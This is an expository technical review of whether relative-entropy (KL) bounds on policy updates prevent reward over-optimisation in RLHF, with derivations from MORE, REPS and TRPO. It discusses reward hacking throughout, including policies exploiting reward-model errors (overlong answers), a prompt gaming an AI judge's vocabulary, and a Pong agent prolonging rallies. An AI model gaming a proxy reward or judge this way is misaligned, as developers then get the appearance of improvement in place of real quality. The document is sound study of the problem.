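# Do relative-entropy bounds on policy updates limit reward over-optimisation in RLHF?

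## Learned rewards, over-optimisation and relative entropy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A training run produces far more answers than anyone could read, so developers train a second model to predict the judgements, then train the language model to score well on those predictions. The predictions are only partly accurate. If training goes on long enough, the language model tends to settle on answers that the second model overrates, and the scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

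A common safeguard against over-optimisation limits how far training can move the language model, measured in relative entropy (also called Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence). Some methods limit the size of each update, some limit the total movement away from the starting model, and many do both. Researchers disagree about whether such limits prevent over-optimisation or only postpone it.

### The RLHF pipeline

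The usual pipeline has three stages, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model pretrained on large amounts of text and train it further on human-written answers. The result is the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions; here it is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of this model as the reference policy.

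In the next stage, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Comparing answers is easier than scoring them. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $\hat r(x,y)$.

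The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the chance that a rater prefers one response depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Equal scores imply an even chance, a lead of 1 point implies 73%, and a lead of 2 points implies 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

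$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Before averaging, a pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model ranks it correctly by 2 points, and 2.13 if the ranking is wrong by the same margin.

This loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. The loss also constrains scores only for responses similar to those that annotators compared. Scores for other responses are extrapolations, and Zhao warns that these responses become important once a policy starts optimising against the score.

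That optimisation is the third stage. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Then the updated policy writes a new batch. The standard algorithm has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and the standard objective subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

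$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of movement, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is relative entropy, defined below.

Shen and colleagues list four networks in this stage. Training updates the policy and the critic, a helper network that predicts how well a half-written response will score, but leaves the reward model and the reference policy frozen. Freezing the reward model is convenient, but Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the responses compared in its training data typically came from the initial policy. As the policy changes, those data therefore become less representative of what it writes. The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of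 the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this online arrangement preferable. Ackermann and colleagues note that it can be costly, and give that as a reason for using a relative-entropy penalty instead.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats AI judges and automatic checkers, such as unit tests, as imperfect stand-ins for what developers want, just like learned reward models. Of these, learned reward models have the most theory and measurement behind them.

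### Proxy error and over-optimisation

Call what the designers want the policy to achieve the true reward, $r(x,y)$, and the reward model's score the proxy reward. The difference on a given response, $\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)$, is the proxy error. Its average over the responses that a policy actually writes is the proxy gap:

$$g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)\big]$$

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this convention. Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and use the name for single responses, so readers need to check signs when comparing papers.

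The proxy gap can change while the reward model stays fixed, because the policy shifts probability onto responses where the reward model's errors are large.

Answer length is a common example. Suppose annotators compared answers of between 50 and 300 words, and the longer answer was usually better because it covered more. The reward model learns to give one point per hundred words. The true reward follows the same rule up to 300 words, then falls by one point for every further hundred because readers find the extra text tedious. A policy that writes 200-word answers earns 2 points on both measures, and one that writes 300-word answers earns 3 on both. At 600 words the proxy reward is 6 and the true reward is 0, so the proxy gap is 6. These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues mention that their optimised policies had produced very long answers where people would have preferred short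 ones.

In this example, over-optimisation begins past 300 words, where proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls. Wahi defines it as an increase in average proxy reward and a decrease in average true reward from one training step to the next. A widening proxy gap alone is not over-optimisation. If proxy reward rises by 6 and true reward by 1, the gap grows by 5, but the policy has still improved. A reward model that overrates every response by the same amount has a large gap but does no harm, because it ranks responses exactly as the true reward does.

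There is also a middle case, in which the score is exploited but quality does not change. Wahi gives an example from automated prompt editing, where no weights change. An edited prompt raised the pass rate an AI judge gave for one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job.

Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms, two of which recur in work on reward models. In the regressional form, choosing whatever scores highest on a noisy measure also selects for favourable noise. In the extremal form, optimisation leads to unfamiliar cases where the relationship between the measure and the goal no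 longer holds.

The two have different consequences for true reward. Gao and colleagues work out the regressional case for a true reward and an independent error that both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true reward:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

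If the error varies as much as the true reward does, only half of every gain in the score is real. True reward rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. It can fall only if the errors violate these assumptions or some other mechanism is involved, and Gao and colleagues expect the extremal effect to explain most of the declines they measured. The 600-word answer is an example of the extremal effect, because no annotator compared answers of that length.

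True reward is not directly observable, which makes over-optimisation hard to study. Experiments commonly replace human judges with a gold reward model, a stronger reward model that can score as many responses as the experimenter wants.

### Relative entropy

Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy $\pi$ and an old policy $\pi_0$ answering the same prompt,

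$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

To calculate the relative entropy of a new policy with respect to the old one, we sample responses from the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the new policy than under the old, and average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Relative entropy is zero only when the policies are identical, and it is infinite if the new policy can produce a response that the old one could not.

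Take a single behaviour, say opening an answer with praise for the question, and suppose training raises it from 1% of responses to 50%. Half of the new policy's responses have become 50 times more probable, and the other half have gone from a 99% share to a 50% share:

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} = 1.956 - 0.342 = 1.61 \text{ nats}$$

If nothing else about the responses changes, that is the whole divergence; any other change adds to it. Raising the behaviour from 1% to 100% of responses takes $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. If it began at one response in a million, raising it to 100% takes 13.8 nats. The divergence required depends on how rare the behaviour was initially, regardless of whether it was good or bad.

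Relative entropy is asymmetric, although it is often called a distance. Averaging over the old policy's responses instead gives 0.64 nats for the same change from 1% to 50%, because the old policy seldom produces the behaviour that became more common. The reference penalty in RLHF averages over the new policy. Limits on single updates often average over the old one, but the choice matters less there because the two directions give nearly the same value for small changes. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) also points out that the classical guarantee of improvement at each update holds with either direction.

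Relative entropy also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. Raising a probability from 1% to 10% gives a relative entropy of 0.144 nats, and raising it from 10% to 50% gives 0.511 nats, for a total of 0.655. Raising it directly from 1% to 50% gives 1.614. Adding up the relative entropies of small updates can therefore badly understate how far the policy has moved from where it began.

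A relative-entropy figure in nats means little unless one knows whether it is per token or per response. A language model writes a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. PPO-style RLHF, as Shen and colleagues describe it, applies a relative-entropy penalty at every token but the reward model's score only at the last. Divergence also accumulates along the response, so an average of 0.01 nats per token amounts to 5 nats over a response of 500 tokens.

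### Two anchors under one name

RLHF measures a policy's divergence from two other policies. An update bound limits how far one update can move the policy from the previous one, which generated the current batch of responses and is replaced with every batch. A reference bound limits total divergence from the reference policy, which stays fixed. The penalty with coefficient $\beta$ in the objective above is a soft version of the reference bound, since it penalises divergence without capping it.

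Bounding each policy update and bounding the policy's distance from a reference policy guard against different errors. After scoring a batch of the previous policy's responses, the algorithm uses them to estimate how changes to the policy would affect the reward. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this estimate as a first-order approximation that is exact at the previous policy and dependable only near it. An update bound keeps the new policy close enough for the estimate to be dependable. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that developers want to reuse one batch for several updates without destabilising training. In RLHF, however, the estimate is of the proxy reward, so a policy can reliably improve on the proxy at every update without getting better at what the proxy is supposed to measure. A reference bound is meant to limit the effect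 of the reward model's own errors by keeping the policy near the kind of response that annotators compared.

Both often appear in a single formula. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used successor to PPO that drops the critic, compares each token's probability with its probability under the previous policy and stops rewarding changes beyond a set ratio. It separately subtracts a penalty for divergence from the reference policy. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) states that the two policies "serve different purposes".

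Papers use "trust region" to describe keeping a policy close to either a recent policy or the frozen reference. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* uses it for a region around the current policy, while Zhao calls the penalty towards the frozen reference a trust-region penalty. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a trust region by divergence from "a fixed reference policy", but gives the previous policy as a typical choice, which is fixed only until the next batch. A report that a run stayed inside its trust region could therefore mean that the policy moved little since the last batch or little since training began. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two. They observe that PPO implicitly penalises divergence from a recent policy and that this also slows the growth of divergence from the initial one, though slowing that growth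 is weaker than limiting it.

### Three positions

One position is that training should bound each policy update, because any fitted model of the reward is reliable only near the data it was fitted to. Training should therefore take a short step, gather new evaluations, refit the model and repeat. Algorithms such as MORE and TRPO, which both predate RLHF for language models, put such a bound on each update. How well this argument applies to RLHF for language models depends heavily on the refitting, which the standard pipeline omits for the reward model.

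Another approach is to bound the policy's total divergence from the reference policy. If the reward model stays frozen, the policy should stay close to the responses used to fit that model. Ackermann and colleagues give this as the usual rationale for the reference penalty, and add that the penalty restricts how much the policy can learn. Some recent training recipes that use rule-based rewards have dropped the penalty.

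The remaining position is that relative entropy is the wrong measure, whichever policy it is measured from. Gao and colleagues observe that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while very small, targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially and add little divergence. Wahi argues that distance alone does not determine how vulnerable a training method is, because the reward model may be badly wrong near the starting policy yet accurate along a much longer path. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the reference penalty "a last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a faulty reward can do but does not correct the fault. On this view, the constraint or the reward itself should account for where the reward model is likely to be wrong.

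## The case for bounding each update

The case for taking short steps and refitting the model between them comes largely from robotics, where an evaluation may require a full trial on a machine, so an optimiser can test only a limited number of options. If it relies everywhere on a model fitted to those few results, it will move to wherever the model most overestimates performance.

Abdolmaleki, Lioutikov and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Relative Entropy Stochastic Search* (MORE), warned that an inaccurate fitted model can contain a false optimum and mislead the search, which amounts to over-optimisation. They therefore chose to "only exploit the surrogate model locally", where a surrogate is a fitted stand-in for the real objective. Arenz, Zhong and Neumann (2019), in *Trust-Region Variational Inference with Gaussian Mixture Models*, adapted MORE to a statistical problem and also justified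 keeping its bound on the grounds that the surrogate is valid only locally.

### From the natural gradient to relative entropy

The bound itself goes back to Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, although Kakade was solving a different problem. Gradient ascent changes a policy's parameters in whichever direction raises reward fastest for a step of given length. Ordinarily "length" means the size of the change in the parameters, which is arbitrary, since measuring one parameter in different units changes the direction. Kakade measured length by how much the action probabilities change, using the Fisher information matrix:

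$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\top}\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $F^{-1}$.

The Fisher matrix is also the second-order form of relative entropy. For a small change $d$ in the parameters,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta+d}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} F(\theta)\, d$$

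There is no first-order term because relative entropy has its minimum, zero, at $d=0$. Course slides from Harvard show that the second derivative is $F$. Fixing the length of a natural-gradient step therefore approximately fixes its relative entropy. Equal changes in probability can produce very different relative entropies. Raising a behaviour from 50% to 51% of responses produces a relative entropy of 0.0002 nats, while raising it from 1% to 2% produces 0.0039, about twenty times as much.

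Kakade's paper describes a metric and never mentions relative entropy. In *Covariant Policy Search*, Bagnell and Schneider (2003) derived a metric from the distribution over whole paths that a controller produces. Later researchers credit them with the link to relative entropy.

One of Kakade's experiments gives an early hint of the data problem that later work took up. In a toy world with two states, a policy trained with the ordinary gradient settled into the less rewarding state and almost stopped visiting the better one, whose share of visits fell from 0.2 to $10^{-7}$. An algorithm learning from samples would have had practically no data on the better state. The natural gradient avoided this and reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. In Tetris, an older method that jumped straight to the apparently best actions improved quickly and then collapsed, while the natural gradient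 improved more slowly without collapsing.

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (REPS), dropped the approximation and bounded relative entropy directly. They also gave a new reason for the bound. The textbook problem is to find the policy with the highest return, without reference to data, so a method that solves it literally may discard anything that did badly in a small sample. Suppose a table-tennis robot has tried its backhand three times and missed each time through bad luck. An update based only on observed returns eliminates the backhand, and the robot never collects the data that would correct the mistake. This is called optimisation bias, and Peters and colleagues attribute it to undersampling, model errors and sometimes the update step itself.

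REPS maximises expected reward while keeping the new distribution of states and actions within $\varepsilon$ nats of the observed one. The solution reweights the old policy:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

The Bellman error $\delta(s,a)$ measures how much better an action turned out than expected from the state's estimated value. The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the reweighting, and the algorithm chooses it to satisfy the bound. Van Hoof, Neumann and Peters add in *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss* that the current policy retains information from older samples that the algorithm no longer stores. An update that fits the latest batch too closely overwrites that information.

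The bound protects rare actions less. If it limits the relative entropy of the new distribution with respect to the old, eliminating an action that makes up 5% of the data requires $-\ln 0.95$, or 0.051 nats, so a bound of 0.02 nats prevents it. But a single update within that bound can almost eliminate an action that makes up less than about 2% of the data.

Peters and colleagues tested REPS on three small problems, averaging 150 runs, and it beat both the ordinary and the natural policy gradient. The results were less encouraging when a simulated robot had to choose among table-tennis strokes. Despite the bound on each update, REPS could converge too early, at a success rate of about 39%, when it started from a policy that succeeded about 24% of the time. From better starting policies it reached up to 59%.

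### MORE, step by step

MORE addresses that weakness by adding a second constraint. It searches for a vector $\theta$, such as a robot controller's settings, that maximises an objective $R(\theta)$ it can evaluate but not inspect. Its search distribution over $\theta$ is always Gaussian. The search distribution corresponds to the policy in RLHF, a sampled $\theta$ to a response, and the surrogate to the reward model.

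Each iteration draws samples from the current distribution $q$, evaluates them on the real objective, fits a surrogate and solves for a new distribution $\pi$:

$$\max_{\pi} \int \pi(\theta)\,R(\theta)\,d\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q) \le \varepsilon, \qquad H(\pi) \ge \beta$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how spread out the distribution is. The first constraint bounds each update, and the second stops the search from narrowing too fast.

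To solve the problem, attach a price $\eta$ to relative entropy and a price $\omega$ to lost entropy, then set the derivative with respect to $\pi(\theta)$ to zero. This gives

$$(\eta+\omega)\ln \pi(\theta) = R(\theta) + \eta \ln q(\theta) + \text{constant}$$

and therefore

$$\pi(\theta) \propto q(\theta)^{\frac{\eta}{\eta+\omega}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(\theta)}{\eta+\omega}\right)$$

The new distribution is a geometric average of the old distribution and the exponentiated reward. A high $\eta$ keeps the new distribution close to the old one, and a high $\omega$ flattens it. With $\omega=0$, the formula reduces to the version of REPS for whole trials.

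The prices come from minimising the dual function, which depends on only two numbers however many parameters $\theta$ has:

$$g(\eta,\omega) = \eta\varepsilon - \omega\beta + (\eta+\omega)\ln\!\int q(\theta)^{\frac{\eta}{\eta+\omega}}\exp\!\left(\frac{R(\theta)}{\eta+\omega}\right)d\theta$$

Arenz and colleagues write out its derivatives. The derivative in $\eta$ is $\varepsilon$ minus the actual relative entropy, and the derivative in $\omega$ is the actual entropy minus $\beta$. At the minimum, each constraint either holds with equality or is slack and has a multiplier of zero.

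For an arbitrary $R$ the integral has no closed form. MORE therefore replaces $R$ with a quadratic surrogate, $\hat R(\theta) = -\tfrac12\theta^{\top}A\theta + \theta^{\top}a + a_0$. The logarithm of a Gaussian is also quadratic, so the new distribution is again Gaussian. Hüttenrauch and Neumann (2022), in *Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control*, give the update in its simplest form. Write $\Lambda$ for the inverse of the covariance matrix and $m$ for $\Lambda$ times the mean. Then

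$$\Lambda_{\text{new}} = \frac{\eta\Lambda_{\text{old}} + A}{\eta+\omega}, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = \frac{\eta\, m_{\text{old}} + a}{\eta+\omega}$$

A one-dimensional case can be done by hand. Let the old distribution be $N(0,1)$ and the surrogate a straight line with positive slope $a$. Then $A=0$, and the update changes the mean but not the spread, so the entropy floor has no effect and $\omega=0$. The new distribution is $N(a/\eta,\,1)$. The relative entropy between two Gaussians of variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means, so

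$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{\eta}\right)^2 = \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{a}{\eta} = \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the mean moves by 0.2, whatever the surrogate's slope. If the surrogate predicts ten times the reward for the same move, $\eta$ rises tenfold and the step length stays the same. A hard bound is appealing because overestimating the reward gain does not lengthen the step.

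Suppose the real objective is $R(\theta) = \theta - \tfrac12\theta^2$, which peaks at 1, and the surrogate is its best straight-line fit near zero, which has slope 1. For a step of 0.2 from zero, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.2, and the real average gain is 0.18. For a step of 3, it predicts a gain of 3, but the real result is a loss of 1.5. Without a bound on the step, the surrogate has no maximum, so the search would increase $\theta$ indefinitely.

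With no limits on the update, the best distribution puts all its probability on $\theta = 1$, which ends the search. That is fine here because a quadratic surrogate fits this objective perfectly, but it would be a mistake if the surrogate were slightly wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and no entropy floor, the mean moves to 0.16 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.84. Narrowing the distribution accounts for 0.007 of the 0.02 nats here, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues observe that it usually accounts for most of the relative entropy, which is why they added the floor. They set it so that the distribution's entropy above a fixed minimum can fall by at most 1% per iteration.

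### How well MORE worked

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested MORE on 15-dimensional versions of two standard functions: Rosenbrock, which has a long curved valley, and Rastrigin, which has many local optima. They compared it with REPS, PoWER (another policy-search method) and two evolutionary algorithms, CMA-ES and NES. Each iteration evaluated 15 new samples, too few to fit the 136 coefficients of a quadratic surrogate in 15 dimensions, so MORE fitted its surrogate to the latest 150 samples. MORE learned faster and finished with better results on both functions, although it needed about five times as much computing time.

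A simulated planar robot arm then had to reach set points with its tip. MORE again did best with 5 joints and 25 parameters. With 30 joints and 150 parameters, its average reward was −6,571, compared with −15,460 for CMA-ES. It also did best when the arm had to reach into a narrow hole without hitting the walls, and when a robot had to bounce a ball into a cup.

These tests compare whole algorithms, so they do not show how much of the advantage came from the bound. In NeurIPS's review file for *Model-Based Relative Entropy Stochastic Search*, a referee asked whether the advantage came from the entropy floor or the quadratic model. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replied with an extra comparison on Rosenbrock, where the best possible score is zero. REPS scored −11.60, REPS with the entropy floor −7.14, and MORE −0.0001. The floor helped, but most of the improvement came with the quadratic model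 and the exact calculation of the bound that the model allows. All three algorithms bounded relative entropy, so even this comparison does not show what would happen without a bound.

Another referee objected that an optimiser in a terrible region should take a large step out of it. The reply was that MORE is a local search and that large steps would make it unstable. The reply also included the rule of thumb that the distribution should move less when an iteration uses fewer samples. The right $\varepsilon$ therefore depends on how much evidence supports the surrogate.

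Hüttenrauch and Neumann (Neumann had also worked on MORE) later reported that the original algorithm often falls short of ranking-based methods such as CMA-ES. On the 15-dimensional Rosenbrock function, raising $\varepsilon$ made it diverge. This result is the closest these papers come to a direct test of the bound, and it supports having one. A single limit is crude, though. In their experiments, loosening it mostly produced large changes in the covariance, when they wanted a larger step in the mean.

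They therefore bounded the mean and the covariance separately. The default bound for the mean is 0.5 nats, which by the formula above allows a move of one standard deviation per update. The default for the covariance is about 0.02 nats in 15 dimensions. The separate bounds, together with simpler surrogate fitting and a better entropy schedule, improved results on almost all of 24 benchmark functions. An update of a given size in nats can evidently be safe or ruinous depending on what it changes.

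### The TRPO theorem

MORE justifies its bound with an argument supported by experiments, whereas *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proves a guarantee. The guarantee applies to a sequence of decisions, in which a policy moves through states, chooses an action in each and collects rewards. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

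Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward, with rewards $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The advantage $A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is in state $s$ than the old policy's average choice there. The theorem states that

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;-\; C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

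The left-hand side is what the new policy actually earns. The first term on the right is a prediction made from the old policy's experience:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_{\text{old}}(s)$ is how often the old policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. The prediction's only error comes from using the old policy's states with the new policy's actions. A policy that acts differently will reach different states, where its new actions may work out worse. The second term on the right is a penalty large enough to cover this error in the worst case. It grows with the largest divergence in any state, the largest possible advantage $A_{\max}$ and how far ahead rewards count.

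In the proof, the two policies run side by side and make the same choice whenever possible. The prediction correctly accounts for their first disagreement, so only later disagreements cause error. If the chance of disagreement at each step is at most $\alpha$, the error is therefore of order $\alpha^2$, and relative entropy bounds $\alpha^2$ from above. This bound holds for relative entropy in either direction, which is why *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* can replace TRPO's old-to-new divergence with the new-to-old divergence that MORE uses.

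Steady improvement follows in two lines. Call the whole right-hand side $M(\pi)$. At the old policy the penalty is zero, so $M(\pi_{\text{old}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}})$. If the new policy maximises $M$, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge M(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge M(\pi_{\text{old}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

and repeating the procedure can never reduce $J$.

The guarantee is far too cautious to use directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, $C$ is 39,600. A divergence of 0.01 nats then gives a penalty of 396, although under those assumptions no update could change the total reward by more than 100. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm replaces it with a hard limit on the divergence averaged over states, set at 0.01 in all their experiments. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved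 that a limit on the average also bounds how far performance can fall in one update, though it does not rule out a fall.

In practice, TRPO usually improved steadily. It learned to swim, hop and walk in simulation, whereas the natural gradient method, which used a fixed penalty instead of a limit on each update, never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. TRPO beat earlier methods on only some of the Atari games.

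*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives a version for language models, where rewards are usually undiscounted and the original constant would be infinite. For responses of up to $T$ tokens the penalty becomes

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,\big(D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}\big)^2$$

where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}$ is the largest share of next-token probability that the update moves at any point in any response. For 500-token responses, the penalty exceeds the largest possible change in average reward once that share reaches 0.2%. The same paper gives a tighter version based on the average shift. With $T=1$ the penalty disappears, because there are no later tokens for a changed choice to affect. The theorem concerns errors that arise from acting in sequence, and it would have nothing to correct in a one-token task, however bad the reward.

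Both versions of the theorem hold for any reward function. If the reward is a reward model's score, then $J$ is average proxy reward, and the theorem guarantees improvement only in proxy reward. The change in true reward equals the change in proxy reward minus the change in the proxy gap, and the theorem has no term for the gap. In the earlier answer-length example, the policy's answers could grow from 300 words to 600 through a series of updates that each satisfy the theorem.

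The theorem also assumes that the advantages are exact. Schulman and colleagues say their theory ignores errors in estimating them, though they expect earlier arguments to cover such errors. In 2014, Levine and Abbeel used a relative-entropy limit to keep a policy within the region where a learned model of a robot's dynamics was valid. Schulman and colleagues contrast that purpose with their own. Levine and Abbeel's purpose is closer to MORE's and to the one that matters when the reward model is faulty, but TRPO's proof does not serve it.

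### The refitting condition

MORE's argument covers a faulty model of the objective, but only because MORE evaluates new samples on the real objective at every iteration and refits the surrogate around the current distribution. Abdolmaleki and colleagues rely on this when they say that the surrogate's error vanishes as the search distribution shrinks. The quadratic surrogate only has to be accurate in the region that the latest samples came from, and the update bound keeps most of the next distribution in that region.

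In the one-dimensional example, the straight-line surrogate for $\theta - \tfrac12\theta^2$, fitted to samples around a mean $\mu$, has slope $1-\mu$. If the optimiser refits the surrogate after each step of 0.2, the slope falls from 1 to 0.8 after the first step, then to 0.6, and reaches zero after five steps, when the mean is at the peak. Without refitting, the slope stays at 1 and the mean passes the peak at the same speed. After ten steps, each within the bound of 0.02 nats, the real average is back where it started, but the surrogate has risen by 2.

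In RLHF, each new batch updates the estimate of how to raise proxy reward. This estimate meets the refitting condition, so the case for bounding each update carries over well. A frozen reward model does not meet the condition. Scoring more responses does not correct its errors, because it gives the same response the same score every time, whereas the errors in noisy robot trials vary and average out over repeated trials.

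*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using a reward predictor that normally received new human comparisons throughout training. In a variant where all the comparisons came from the start of the run, the agents did poorly because their behaviour moved away from what the comparisons covered and the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. The paper concludes that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

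That experiment varied when the comparisons arrived, not how far each update could move the policy, so it is evidence for refitting the reward model but does not measure what a bound adds. With a frozen reward model, a bound still keeps each new policy close to the last one. But without new human judgements of the last policy's responses, staying close to them does not ensure that the reward model is accurate.

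## Whether bounded updates add up to a bounded total change

A training run makes hundreds of updates or more, so bounding each one limits over-optimisation only if the total change also stays bounded, which in general it does not. With a frozen reward model, a series of bounded updates moves the policy along the same path as steadily weakening the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. A tighter bound slows movement along that path but does not change where it leads.

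### Composing the updates

Take a single prompt and a frozen reward model $\hat r$. Suppose update $j$ exactly solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big] - \eta_j\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{j-1}\big)$$

where $\eta_j$ is the price of divergence from the previous policy. Under a hard bound, the algorithm chooses $\eta_j$ so that the divergence comes out at $\varepsilon$. The solution is MORE's update without the entropy floor:

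$$\pi_j(y) \propto \pi_{j-1}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\eta_j}\right)$$

The next update multiplies this policy by another factor of the same kind. Exponents add, so after $k$ updates

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\hat r(y)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\eta_j}\right)$$

The formula for the final policy does not contain the intermediate policies. A reference penalty of strength $\beta$ has the solution $\pi_0(y)\exp(\hat r(y)/\beta)$, up to normalisation. The $k$ updates therefore produce the same policy as a single reference penalty with $1/\beta = \sum_{j} 1/\eta_j$, where $\eta_j$ is the penalty strength in update $j$. Ackermann and colleagues derive the case in which this strength is the same for every update. For example, ten exact updates with a penalty strength of 1 give the same policy as one reference penalty of strength 0.1.

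All these policies belong to one family, $\pi_\lambda \propto \pi_0\exp(\lambda\hat r)$, in which $\lambda$ measures how far optimisation has gone. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use the family to follow total divergence and true reward as $\lambda$ increases. Differentiating gives the rates of change:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat r] = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat r), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda\|\pi_0) = \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat r), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r,\hat r)$$

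Proxy reward never falls, because a variance cannot be negative. True reward falls wherever the two rewards covary negatively across the current policy's responses. The bound $\varepsilon$ appears in none of these formulas. Lowering it raises the multipliers $\eta_j$, so each update adds less to $\lambda$ and the run takes more updates to reach the point where true reward peaks.

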